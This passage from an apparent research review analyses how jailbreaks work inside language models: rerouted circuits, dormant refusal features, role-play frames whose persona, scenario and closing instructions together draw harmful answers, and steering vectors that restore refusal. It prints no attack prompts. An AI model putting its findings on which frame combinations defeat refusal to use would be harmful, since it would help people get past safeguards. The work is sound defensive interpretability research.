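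There is some doubt about the successes too. One begins by describing the model as responsible and ethical, and another begins with what looks like a warning. The team generated only ten tokens of each answer. They say that longer versions continue with technical content, but it would have been better to have an independent judge read complete answers, especially since relabeling one answer would noticeably change the correlation.

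### What the path measure detects

Even with perfect labels, $R$ would be a poor measure of whether information takes a new path. If a path has a strength of 0.04 in the clean run, $R$ is 1 whether the path doubles to 0.08 under attack or disappears. For a path with positive strength, a value above 1 means that the path more than doubled or changed sign. Three of the four successes have averages above 1, so some of the clean paths must have changed in this way. Those paths may have become much stronger and still carried information. $R$ also excludes paths that exist only in the attacked run.

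According to an appendix, the edges also connect features only at the same token position in neighbouring layers. When a head shifts its attention from the request to the attack text, it changes the connections between positions, which these graphs omit. The study therefore can't test whether diverted attention changes the path. It measures changes in the strength of chains of MLP features within single positions.

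The appendices contain a larger test with 500 pairs and 42 successes. The clean and attacked prompts in this test were about unrelated topics, and the rerouting value was zero for every pair. Wagle and colleagues explain that their program compares only paths that both graphs share, and these graphs shared almost no nodes. The program thus returns zero when the computation has changed completely, which is when a measure of rerouting should be highest. They fairly treat this as a limit on where the method applies rather than as evidence against their theory, but it means the larger dataset provides no replication. The average number of suppressed nodes also rose from 2.8 to 714, which suggests that the count depends heavily on the choice of clean prompt.

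The original correlation also fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258) when the team repeated the analysis of the 30 pairs using layers 0 to 15, and the new rerouting values were essentially unrelated to the old ones (correlation −0.059). The team attributes this to poor transcoders in some of the added layers and argues that layers 0 to 5 are more reliable. But by their own measurements, the transcoder explains only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5, and any path from layer 0 to layer 5 passes through both.

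The graphs still reproduce the model's output well, but only because of their error nodes. On ten prompts, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.0014 with these nodes and 46.96 without them. The team measured paths that run through features, so the error nodes don't make those paths more accurate.

### The failed ablations

Wagle and colleagues also tested whether emergent features cause the jailbreaks. In each of the four successful attacks, they set the three emergent features with the largest increases to zero. The model didn't go back to refusing in any of the four attacks.

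They suggest that the attack spreads its effect over many features, and that the rest compensate when some are removed. The three ablated features did account for only about 15% of the total emergent activation in the dataset. But one of the successful attacks had only three emergent features, so the ablation should have removed them all. In that case, something outside the emergent set kept the model compliant, perhaps in later layers, in attention, or in features that the clean question also activated. Another possibility is that the emergent features reflected the topic of the attack and never caused compliance.

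The paper's jailbreak results cover only Llama-2 7B, although its abstract reports experiments on several open models. A second model, Pythia 6.9B, appears only in a comparison of transcoder quality. The tested interventions failed, although the abstract reports that targeted interventions improve robustness. The decomposition into suppressed, emergent and rerouted parts is useful for organising an analysis, but this study is weak evidence that rerouting explains jailbreaks.

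### Refusal features that switch on when others fail

Redundancy is still a plausible reason for an ablation to fail, and there is direct evidence of redundancy in refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sparse autoencoder features whose removal makes Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with plain harmful requests. They started with features close to the refusal direction and removed more of them until the model complied. They then tested the features in random blocks of five and kept a block only if it substantially changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I". Across 861 requests, this left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. With these features removed, Llama gave harmful answers to about 70% of the requests and Gemma to 33%.

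The team found that 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the requests for which they seemed critical. When the team left these inactive features in place and removed only the active ones, the number of harmful answers fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features probably switch on once the active ones are removed and help restore the refusal, which would explain why removing them matters even though their output is initially zero.

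A small invented model shows how this defeats tests of single components. Let $h$ be the evidence of harm that reaches the end of the prompt, and let two features $a$ and $b$ promote refusal:

$$a = h, \qquad b = \max(0,\, 2h - 3a), \qquad \text{push towards refusal} = 2a + b$$

On a harmful request with $h = 1$, feature $a$ is 1 and feature $b$ is 0, because $a$ keeps $b$ off. The push towards refusal is 2. If researchers remove $a$, $b$ rises to 2 and the push is still 2. If they remove $b$, nothing changes, because $b$ was already inactive. Removing both lowers the push to 0, although neither feature seems to matter when removed alone.

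In Llama, 74% of the real dormant features became active on special template tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every prompt. This marker comes before the request, so a feature that becomes active there must be responding to the ablation. This could be a backup mechanism or a sign that removing many features at once disrupts the model.

Prakash and colleagues found some link to refusal when they activated the dormant features on harmless requests. A moderate increase made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful, and a larger one made it refuse to discuss the topic. In Llama, activating the features produced mostly broken text containing the word "no". Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage doesn't explain why the selected features matter.

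The team then searched for further features with a factorisation machine, a classifier that weights pairs of features as well as single ones. When they removed only the newly found features in Llama, the model answered 330 of the 372 requests mentioned above. This also switched off an average of 12% of the active features found earlier and reduced the activity of the others by 81%. Many of the new features therefore seem to feed the earlier ones rather than act as independent alternatives. In Gemma, removing only the new features made the model answer just eight requests. A list of components that all affect refusal can therefore include both backups and successive steps of one path, and researchers need to remove components in combination to tell these apart.

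All of these experiments used plain requests, and the redundancy they found is in how models produce refusals. They don't establish Wagle and colleagues' proposal that compliance under attack has similar backups. Prakash and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts for future work.

Dormant refusal features would also make attacks harder. In the invented model, an attack that suppressed only $a$ would switch on $b$ and fail. An attack that kept the evidence of harm from reaching the end of the prompt would set $h$ to 0, leaving both features inactive. This may be one reason why optimised suffixes act so strongly on attention at the assistant-start tokens, though nobody has tested this directly. To test it, researchers could measure the dormant features during GCG attacks, then restore attention to the request while keeping the usual refusal features ablated, and check whether the dormant features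 switch on.

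## Role-play prompts taken apart piece by piece

A role-play prompt consists of ordinary sentences with different purposes, unlike an optimised suffix, whose parts have no meaning of their own. Some sentences assign the model an identity, some describe a situation, and some specify the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues removed each kind separately and measured what changed in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

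The researchers wrote four role-play frames: an academic analysis of threats, a military intelligence briefing, an exercise for security testers and a historical case study. Each frame has three parts. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario introduces the request as an event in the situation. The closing instructions, which follow the request, set the task, the rules and the format of the answer. The harmful request keeps its plain wording throughout.

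Without the frames, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With them, the average refusal rate never exceeded 10.4%. In the Llama and Qwen models, the missing system message may account for some of this drop, but the experiments that vary the three parts keep the system message the same.

### One contrast at two positions

Each harmful request has a matched benign partner, and the difference between the model's average states on the two groups measures how clearly it separates them. For plain requests this gives a reference contrast $r$, and for the same requests inside a frame it gives a second contrast $\delta$. The score is the strength of the framed contrast along the plain one:

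$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the frame leaves the contrast along $r$ at full strength, and a score of 0 means none of it remains. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it over the request's own tokens, and refusal transfer when they compute it over the assistant-start tokens.

The table gives both scores for AdvBench requests, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. "Reversed" covers requests that the model refused when asked plainly but did not refuse inside the frame, and "kept" covers requests that it refused both times.

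| Model | Request, reversed | Request, kept | Assistant start, reversed | Assistant start, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The contrast stays strong at the request whether or not the frame stops the model from refusing. It is much weaker at the assistant-start tokens, and weakest there when the model stops refusing. The team calls this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link that carries the distinction from the request to the start of the answer. HarmBench requests show the same pattern at somewhat higher values. Qwen3 scored 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant start, but it never refused a framed request, so it has no "kept" group of cases where refusal continued.

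As expected, Llama's assistant-start scores for reversed refusals were also lower in the frames where it refused less often. It refused only about 1% of AdvBench requests in the academic and military frames, where the scores were 0.10 and 0.06. In the historical frame it refused 13.3%, and the score was 0.26.

### How much the two scores explain

Most of the loss at the assistant start occurs even when the model refuses. The score falls from 1 on plain requests to about 0.3 on framed requests that the model still refuses, and is only 0.15 to 0.21 lower on framed requests it doesn't refuse. If the relay account is right, the signal must stop triggering refusal below some level, which the study doesn't identify.

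Some of the "kept" groups are also very small, so the team repeated the comparison with one shared reference contrast, using only frames with at least 5, 10 or 20 kept refusals. The gap remained in every case and was larger with the shared reference. On AdvBench, with a minimum of 10 kept refusals, it was 0.30 in Llama and about 0.26 in Gemma.

That makes the association fairly solid, but its cause is less clear. Like other measurements at the end of the prompt, the assistant-start score may partly reflect a decision the model has already reached. The strong score at the request is also less surprising because the closing instructions come after the request and can't affect the score there. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have weakened the contrast at that point.

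The score is also a difference between two groups, so it may shrink because harmful requests look more benign inside the frame or because benign requests look more harmful. The second is plausible because the frames mention adversaries and attacks. When Llama answered benign requests in the security-testing frame without the persona, the judge marked 31.4% of the answers as harmful. Reporting each group's average along $r$ would show which group moves.

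A low score can also mean that the contrast has become shorter or turned away from $r$. For example, if the original contrast is $r = (4, 0)$ and the framed contrast is $\delta = (1, 2)$, the score is $4/16 = 0.25$. The framed contrast has 56% of the original's length and a cosine of 0.45 with it, and the product of the two is 0.25. In Llama, the contrast at the assistant start had 29% of its plain length and a cosine of 0.47. At the request, it had 99% of its plain length and a cosine of 0.81.

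Both changes matter, but shortening is more consistently associated with reversed refusals. In all 20 combinations of model, frame and test set, the contrast was shorter for reversed refusals than for kept ones, and in 13 its cosine was also lower. A probe might still separate the two groups perfectly when the average contrast is shorter, so shortening doesn't mean that the information is gone.

### Parts that work together

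The team tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions to find out which part of the frame matters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got each kind of answer, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, both sets of requests and all four frames. "Other" includes safe discussion and answers with too little substance to help anyone.

| Parts present | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other |
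|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

No single part of a role-play prompt raises the rate of harmful answers much. The persona alone adds 3.8 percentage points, but any two parts together bring the rate above 50%.

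With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised them by another 12.4. The team measures how far two parts reinforce each other by comparing the scenario's effect with and without the closing instructions:

$$\text{interaction} = (H_{SU} - H_{U}) - (H_{S} - H_{0})$$

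Here $H$ is the rate of harmful answers, $S$ is the scenario, $U$ is the closing instructions and $0$ is the plain request. The interaction in the table is $(65.8 - 26.4) - (19.3 - 13.9) = 34.0$, and with Qwen3 it is 35.0. If the persona is already present, the four-model interaction becomes −9.2, so the two parts together add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. A ceiling effect may contribute, because the complete frames already get harmful answers to at least 80% of requests.

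The refusal rate alone doesn't determine how many answers are harmful. The persona and scenario together have a refusal rate of 23.6%, almost the same as the scenario and closing instructions, but they produce many fewer harmful answers. Adding the closing instructions to the persona and scenario raises harmful answers by 29.7 percentage points but lowers refusals by only 19.2. Much of the difference comes from answers that were previously too vague to count as harmful. The closing instructions ask for specific content, so they seem to make compliant answers more useful as well as reduce refusals.

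The labels are a weakness of this experiment, because the judge marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. If every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction, the scenario would still add 9.9 points when the closing instructions are present, and the closing instructions would still add 17.9 points when the scenario is present, but the interaction and the persona's effect could change sign. Errors that extreme are unlikely, but it is less certain that the parts help each other than that the scenario and the closing instructions each have a large effect when the other is present.

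### Editing the states before the answer begins

Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to undo the effect of a frame by changing the model's internal states. In this exploratory experiment, which they call repair, they added a multiple of $r - \delta$ to the assistant-start states of framed harmful requests. At strengths of 1.5 to 2, this restored refusal in Llama in 100% of cases for every frame.

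This is weaker evidence for the relay than it seems. Since $\delta$ is small at those tokens, $r - \delta$ is close to $r$, the difference between harmful and harmless averages. This makes $r - \delta$ nearly a refusal direction, and adding a refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. The team also built and tested the direction on the same requests. In Qwen3, repair raised refusals by 99.2 points in the security-testing frame but only 0.2 points in the military one, which would be unexpected if a single link were broken.

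The next experiment addresses the question more directly because it targets one part of the frame at a time. For each part, the researchers averaged the model's states on harmful requests with and without that part. They subtracted the "with" average from the "without" average and added a multiple of the difference to the full prompt's assistant-start states. The table shows the change in harmful answers, in percentage points, on requests not used to compute the edit.

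| Model | Scenario, no persona | Scenario, with persona | Instructions, no persona | Instructions, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | −14.1 | −29.4 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | −68.1 | −33.1 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.4 | −35.0 | +2.6 |

Every edit works on average when the prompt has no persona, but most do little when it has one, although Gemma's scenario edit is a clear exception. The effects also vary widely around these averages. In Llama, the edit for the closing instructions lowered harmful answers by 64.0 points in one frame and layer and raised them by 3.5 in another. The edits are also two to four times as large as the average difference they are meant to reverse, so they push the states well past where they would be without that part of the prompt.

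The overshoot may help explain why the scenario edit also made the models refuse more benign requests. These refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Nearly all of the increase in Llama came from layer 13, one of the two layers, where the edit lowered harmful answers by an average of 81.0 points and raised benign refusals by 66.3. At layer 12, it lowered harmful answers by 27.9 points and raised benign refusals by only 0.8. The milder edit at layer 12 looks like a more selective reversal of the scenario, while the stronger one at layer 13 looks like a general push towards refusal.

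Before the edit at layer 21, 81.8% of Gemma's answers to benign requests in the military frame were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% contained useful help. After the edit, Gemma refused every benign request, yet 43.4% of its answers were useful because the refusals often came with safe advice. The additional refusals therefore mostly replaced answers that were already poor.

### Three heads and an MLP in Llama

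Editing the whole residual stream can't show which components produce an effect, so the team patched individual components in Llama at the assistant-start tokens, using the security-testing frame and AdvBench requests. They first patched attention and MLP outputs in eight layers, then single heads where the attention output mattered. They fixed their choices before the final test on 258 requests.

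The table shows the changes in harmful answers. "Removed" means the team copied the output from the run without the part into the run with it, and "inserted" means the reverse. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

| Part of the frame | Persona present | Component | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | No | Heads 4, 5 and 7, layer 15 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Scenario | No | All attention, layer 15 | −37.2 | +10.9 |
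| Scenario | No | MLP, layer 13 | −23.3 | +7.0 |
| Closing instructions | No | MLP, layer 10 | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Scenario | Yes | MLP, layer 13 | −5.4 | +26.7 |
| Closing instructions | Yes | MLP, layer 10 | −11.2 | +28.7 |

Intervening on only three heads in layer 15 lowered the rate of harmful answers by 56.2 points. That removes most of them, since Llama gave harmful answers to 71.7% of prompts with this scenario and these closing instructions in the steering experiments. Intervening on two groups of three random heads from the same layer, none of them among the selected heads, changed the rate by +0.4 and +16.3 points. The selected heads' effect was almost the same on a separate set of 128 requests. It was 81.2 points on the 32 requests that the team used to choose the heads, which shows how much selection can inflate a result.

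Replacing all the attention in layer 15 has a smaller effect than replacing just three of its heads. The scenario must therefore change the other heads in that layer in ways that partly make refusal more likely. It does the same to some MLPs. In the initial screening, when the team replaced the layer 12 MLP's output with its output from the run without the scenario, harmful answers rose by 30.5 points. Role-play text thus pushes some components towards refusal and others towards a harmful answer, and the model's answer depends on their combined effect.

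For the closing instructions, the MLP in layer 10 was the most effective component. This result is useful because the earlier studies of attention heads revealed little about MLPs.

Patching the three heads raised refusals of harmful requests by 62.8 points and refusals of benign ones by only 0.4. This is partly because each benign request receives states from its own run without the scenario, and the model rarely refused in that run either. The steering edit, by contrast, applies one direction computed from harmful requests to every request. Only 14.3% of answers to benign requests were useful before patching, so it is hard to tell whether the patch preserves good answers.

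### Why inserting a change does less than removing it

When the prompt has no persona, removing a model component's response to the scenario or the closing instructions has a much larger effect than inserting it. This is expected if compliance needs several changes at once.

With the persona present, the same two MLPs show the opposite pattern. Removing their response barely reduces harmful answers, while inserting it raises them by more than 25 points. The persona may supply so much of what the model needs to comply that any one further change can be enough, and no single change is essential when all are present. The model's answers are also consistent with this, since the effects of the scenario and closing instructions reinforce each other without the persona and overlap when it is present. This explanation is based on one frame in one model, and the team does not test it directly.

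The researchers tested whether the three scenario heads respond to the difference between acting something out and analysing it, using pairs of prompts that differed only in that instruction. Llama refused all the "carry it out" versions they sampled and gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the "analyse it" versions. Copying the heads' outputs from the "carry it out" versions into the "analyse it" versions lowered the rate of harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points, consistent with this hypothesis. But copying them between two wordings of "analyse it" also changed the rate, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. The heads respond to the wording of the instruction, but nobody has yet described well which features of the wording they respond to.

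They also tested whether the MLP in layer 10 acts through the three heads in layer 12 that matter for the closing instructions. On 32 requests, replacing the MLP's output lowered harmful answers by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' outputs lowered them by 34.4, and replacing both lowered them by 53.1. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, 75.0 points, which could mean that the MLP acts partly through the heads. If it did, holding the heads at their original outputs should weaken the MLP's effect. Doing so left the effect unchanged, while holding random heads fixed weakened it by 6.2 points, or two requests.

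The study identifies components that influence the answer but not a route between them. It also does not show whether these components act by weakening the contrast at the assistant start. The researchers could test this by measuring the refusal-transfer score after each patch and checking whether it recovers on the same prompts where refusal does.

### A direction for the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a case in which strengthening refusal was not enough to stop role-play prompts, which suggests that role-play does more than weaken refusal. They worked mainly on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which has no attention heads and carries information from token to token in a running memory. When a probe detects a harmful prompt, their defence adds a refusal direction to the model's states throughout the answer.

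Adding this direction as a defence lowered the success rate of attacks that force an agreeable opening from 98.0% to 5.0%, and of attacks framed as fiction from 87.0% to 16.5%. The success rate of a persona attack fell only from 81.5% to 30.0%. With the defence on, 169 of 200 answers began with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without it, but some of them then gave the instructions anyway. This may be because the added direction changed how the answer began, while the persona was still in the prompt and could bring the later text back into character. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer, the same kind of defence raised the persona attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.

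Bosco and Srinivasan computed a persona direction, which is what the role-play text adds to the model's internal state on a harmful request. In Falcon-Mamba, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30. Squaring this gives 0.09, so about 9% of the persona direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction, and adding more of the refusal direction leaves the other 91% unchanged.

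They then tested the two directions separately and together in Falcon-Mamba:

| Edit | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5 |
| Add refusal | 38.0 |
| Remove persona | 79.5 |
| Both | 17.5 |

Removing the persona has almost no effect alone, but it makes adding refusal much more effective. These two repairs depend on each other, much as the parts of a role-play prompt work in combination.

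"Persona direction" is too specific a name for this vector. The role-play text presumably adds a situation, rules and a format as well as a character, and the vector combines the effects of them all. In the experiments that tested the parts separately, the persona had the smallest effect of the three. The vector may therefore reflect the instructions more than the character, and computing a direction for each part would be a simple way to find out.

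### Transformers and other architectures

The relation between the two directions seems to depend on the architecture. Their cosine was negative in the models without attention (−0.30 in both Falcon-Mamba models and −0.49 in RWKV-6) and positive in the transformers (+0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B and +0.74 in Mistral 7B).

But Bosco and Srinivasan measured the two groups of models at different places. In the models without attention, they measured the directions in a layer's fresh output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. In the transformers, they measured them in the residual stream. When they used the transformers' fresh attention output instead, the cosines for the same attack were −0.11 in Mistral and +0.08 in Llama. They acknowledge that the split is as much between measurement sites as between architectures, and the evidence for a real difference between architectures is weak.

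A positive cosine is strange for a jailbreak because it means the role-play text moves the residual stream towards refusal. The model may detect the text as suspicious, which would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that certain heads are more active under attack. Alternatively, the direction may mix refusal with other properties of harmful prompts, since it comes from comparing those prompts with ordinary instructions.

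The angle also affects the repair. Suppose researchers add refusal with strength $\alpha$ and then remove everything along the persona direction, and let $c$ be the cosine between the two. The push that remains along the refusal direction is

$$\alpha\,(1 - c^2)$$

For a second, stronger persona attack on Mistral, $c$ was +0.76 in the residual stream, so removing the persona would also remove 58% of the added refusal. In the attention output, $c$ was −0.02, so removing the persona would remove almost none of it. The attack success rates were consistent with this difference. With directions from the attention output, adding refusal alone lowered attack success from 97.0% to 77.0%, removing the persona alone lowered it to 96.0%, and doing both lowered it to 5.0%. With the combined edit in the residual stream, attack success was 100.0%.

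The angle is probably not the whole reason. A stronger push could make up for losing 58% if the model still wrote coherently. But at most strengths, directions taken from the residual stream made the models produce repetitive text, which the judge could count as a successful attack. In Falcon-Mamba, adding refusal in the residual stream left the second attack's success rate at 100.0% even without persona removal.

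The repair also doesn't work consistently across attacks and models. For the original persona attack on Mistral, a version of it lowered success only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed in RWKV-6 and in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a state-space design. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the refusal direction alone lowered the success of the second persona attack from 98.0% to 11.0%. Whether a persona attack needs a second direction can therefore vary even within one model. As a practical defence, the basic method did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe detected harm.

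### Stating the risk and complying anyway

A strong contrast at the request suggests that the model still detects harm while it plays a role. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, reports that models in role-play can also acknowledge a safety risk in their written reasoning and still give harmful answers. The paper studies this using the concept of moral disengagement, psychologists' name for the ways people excuse themselves from their own standards.

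The model's written reasoning may not parallel the internal measurements, because it is also output and the role-play text can shape it. A model playing a security analyst would probably mention risks because analysts do, so the mention may come from the character and have little to do with the signal that normally triggers refusal. Researchers could test this by comparing the harmfulness signal in answers that mention the risk with the signal in answers that don't.

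Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't seem to help much either. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, the role-play frames still got harmful answers to 91.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 97.4% without it. On HarmBench the rates were 88.6% with thinking and 88.9% without. Part of the drop on AdvBench may be an artefact, because reasoning that ran past the length limit left an empty answer, which did not count as harmful.

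The gap between judgement and action also varies greatly with the subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models identified a harm as wrong but still gave guidance on it in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% about labour abuses and 79% about surveillance. Two role-play studies that draw most of their requests from different domains could therefore find very different gaps, even if the role-play text had the same effect in both.

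## Whether different attacks and models share one mechanism

Role-play frames, optimised suffixes and reworded requests look very different, and researchers have found that they change the model's internal computation in partly different ways. If these changes have something in common, one defence could work even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Otherwise, developers may need a separate fix for each family of attacks.

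### Using one attack's vector against the others

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) make the main case for a shared mechanism. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type, they ran the model on the same requests with and without the attack, and averaged the difference between the two residual streams at the last token of the instruction:

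$$v_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{attacked}} - h_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is 282. The result is a jailbreak vector, the average change that one type of attack makes to the model's state.

If two attacks work in the same way, subtracting the vector of one should undo the other. The team tested this on prompts that had already jailbroken the model, usually 20 per type of attack. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, then subtracted one from the state at every token position in a middle layer. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded. For the last column, the team first removed a direction for harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors.

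| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3 | 2.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

In the first four models, the averages cover 12 to 14 types of attack, and the least effective vector left only 14% of the attacks working. Even the vector for the unreadable GCG suffixes stopped every attack in the three models where the team tested it.

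The Llama results are weaker evidence because few attacks worked on those models. The team had only two types of attack for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, so about half of each average comes from subtracting a vector from the same type of attack it was derived from, which doesn't test transfer.

Subtracting a random vector also stopped many attacks, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the model in general. But random vectors often made the answers noisy or irrelevant, while subtracting jailbreak vectors mostly led to a direct refusal. Steering also lowered MMLU scores, by 16 percentage points for Qwen and by up to 5 for the Llama models. Qwen was also the model in which steering stopped nearly all attacks, so the edit may have been very strong there.

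### What the jailbreak vectors have in common

In the first four models, the jailbreak vectors had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Control vectors for happiness and for translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models, were much less similar to them.

Ball and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks' shared effect was to weaken the model's representation of the request as harmful. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that ChatGPT wrote using most of the same words. The jailbreak vectors for Vicuna and Qwen pointed moderately against this direction, and jailbreak prompts scored lower along it than plain requests did. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

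Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors barely changed how similar they were to one another, but it made most of them much worse at restoring refusal. Much of their similarity therefore has little to do with stopping attacks, and might only reflect the extra instructions in the prompt. In Vicuna 13B, 48% of attacks survived these reduced vectors and 66% survived a random one, so most of the useful transfer depended on the harmfulness direction. In MPT 7B, the reduced vectors worked almost as well as the originals, so the attacks must share something else in that model. (The two Llama 3 models have identical averages and standard deviations for the reduced vectors, which may be a copying error.)

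How much an attack lowers the harmfulness score doesn't predict how well it works. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the score more than most attacks did, but it succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. The "evil confidant" persona lowered the score less in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that lower perceived harmfulness is a central shared mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one.

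The measure of "perceived harmfulness" may also capture refusal. The team took the direction from the end of the instruction, where the model's state can already reflect whether it will refuse, and adding the direction made models refuse harmless questions. When they repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the fall in perceived harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. So the shared change probably combines a weaker harmfulness signal with a weaker refusal signal.

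### Predicting success on unseen attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods. (The paper gives the total as 10,800 attempts, although 300 × 35 is 10,500.) They ran the resulting prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained three probes to predict from the state at the last prompt token whether an attempt would succeed. One probe was linear, and the other two were non-linear (an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer).

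When the test prompts used the same attacks as the training prompts, the probes were over 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The team then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine of them and tested on the tenth. Mean accuracy typically fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The non-linear probes also transferred poorly. The probes transferred consistently better only in Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

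Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. But a probe would also do badly on a new attack if it had only learned to recognise the old ones, even if all of them worked in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could predict success well on familiar attacks by recognising which one was used. Training the probe on one attack at a time, with equal numbers of successes and failures, would prevent this.

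The team also used the probes to steer the models. For the linear probe, with weights $w$, they shifted every state by a fixed amount in one direction. For the non-linear probes, they repeatedly adjusted each state to bring the probe's output closer to a target:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha w \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from the target, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the size of the change. The experiments used only settings that left MMLU scores roughly unchanged. On 100 plain harmful requests, steering with the MLP probe towards a successful jailbreak nearly doubled the attack success rate. Steering away from one lowered the rate more than fine-tuning each model once on the same data did. Steering with the linear probe had weaker effects.

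Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the features behind jailbreaks are non-linear. But the two methods differ in more than the type of probe, because the MLP method calculates a new direction for each state, while the linear method uses the same one for every state. A linear probe can also separate two groups well even when its weights are a poor direction for steering. For example, He and colleagues found that their most accurate probe gave a direction whose associated words made little sense. A fairer comparison would include Ball and colleagues' difference in averages.

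The steering results also suggest that the attacks have something in common. The probes were trained only on attacked prompts, but steering with them changed the answers to plain requests, so the features they detect must affect something that ordinary refusal also depends on.

### How both results can hold

Ball and colleagues compare attacked prompts with plain ones, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful attacks with failed ones. If every attack weakens refusal somewhat, including the attacks that fail, this weakening will appear in all the jailbreak vectors but will be less useful for predicting which attacks succeed.

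A vector can also restore refusal without reversing what the attack did. Suppose three numbers describe the model's state and the first is the push towards refusal. Attack A changes the state by (−3, 4, 0) and attack B by (−3, 0, 4). If researchers subtract A's vector from a state under attack B, the remaining change is

$$(-3, 0, 4) - (-3, 4, 0) = (0, -4, 4)$$

The edit returns the push towards refusal to normal, so the model refuses. But B's effect on the third number remains, and the edit has also disturbed the second, so the state is now about 5.7 units from the plain one, up from 5. A probe trained on A could predict success from either of the first two numbers, and it would fail on B if it relied on the second.

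In a 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues similarly report that the changes in the model's state cluster by type of attack, although the jailbreak vectors resemble one another.

Other studies suggest that different attacks have different initial effects inside the model, but that these effects partly converge. GCG suffixes act through attention at the assistant-start tokens, while persuasion often lowers the harmfulness signal in the user's message. Both can weaken the refusal signal. This doesn't always happen, since GCG and PAIR left the late refusal head of Llama-2 7B fully active. All successful jailbreaks have to make a complying answer more likely than a refusal, so their effects must converge by the output, and it is more useful to ask how much earlier they do.

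To test whether attacks A and B share a mechanism, researchers could subtract A's vector during attack B and check whether B's earlier effects also disappear. For example, if the model refuses again while B's suffix still dominates attention, the vector has acted after the point where the attack took effect.

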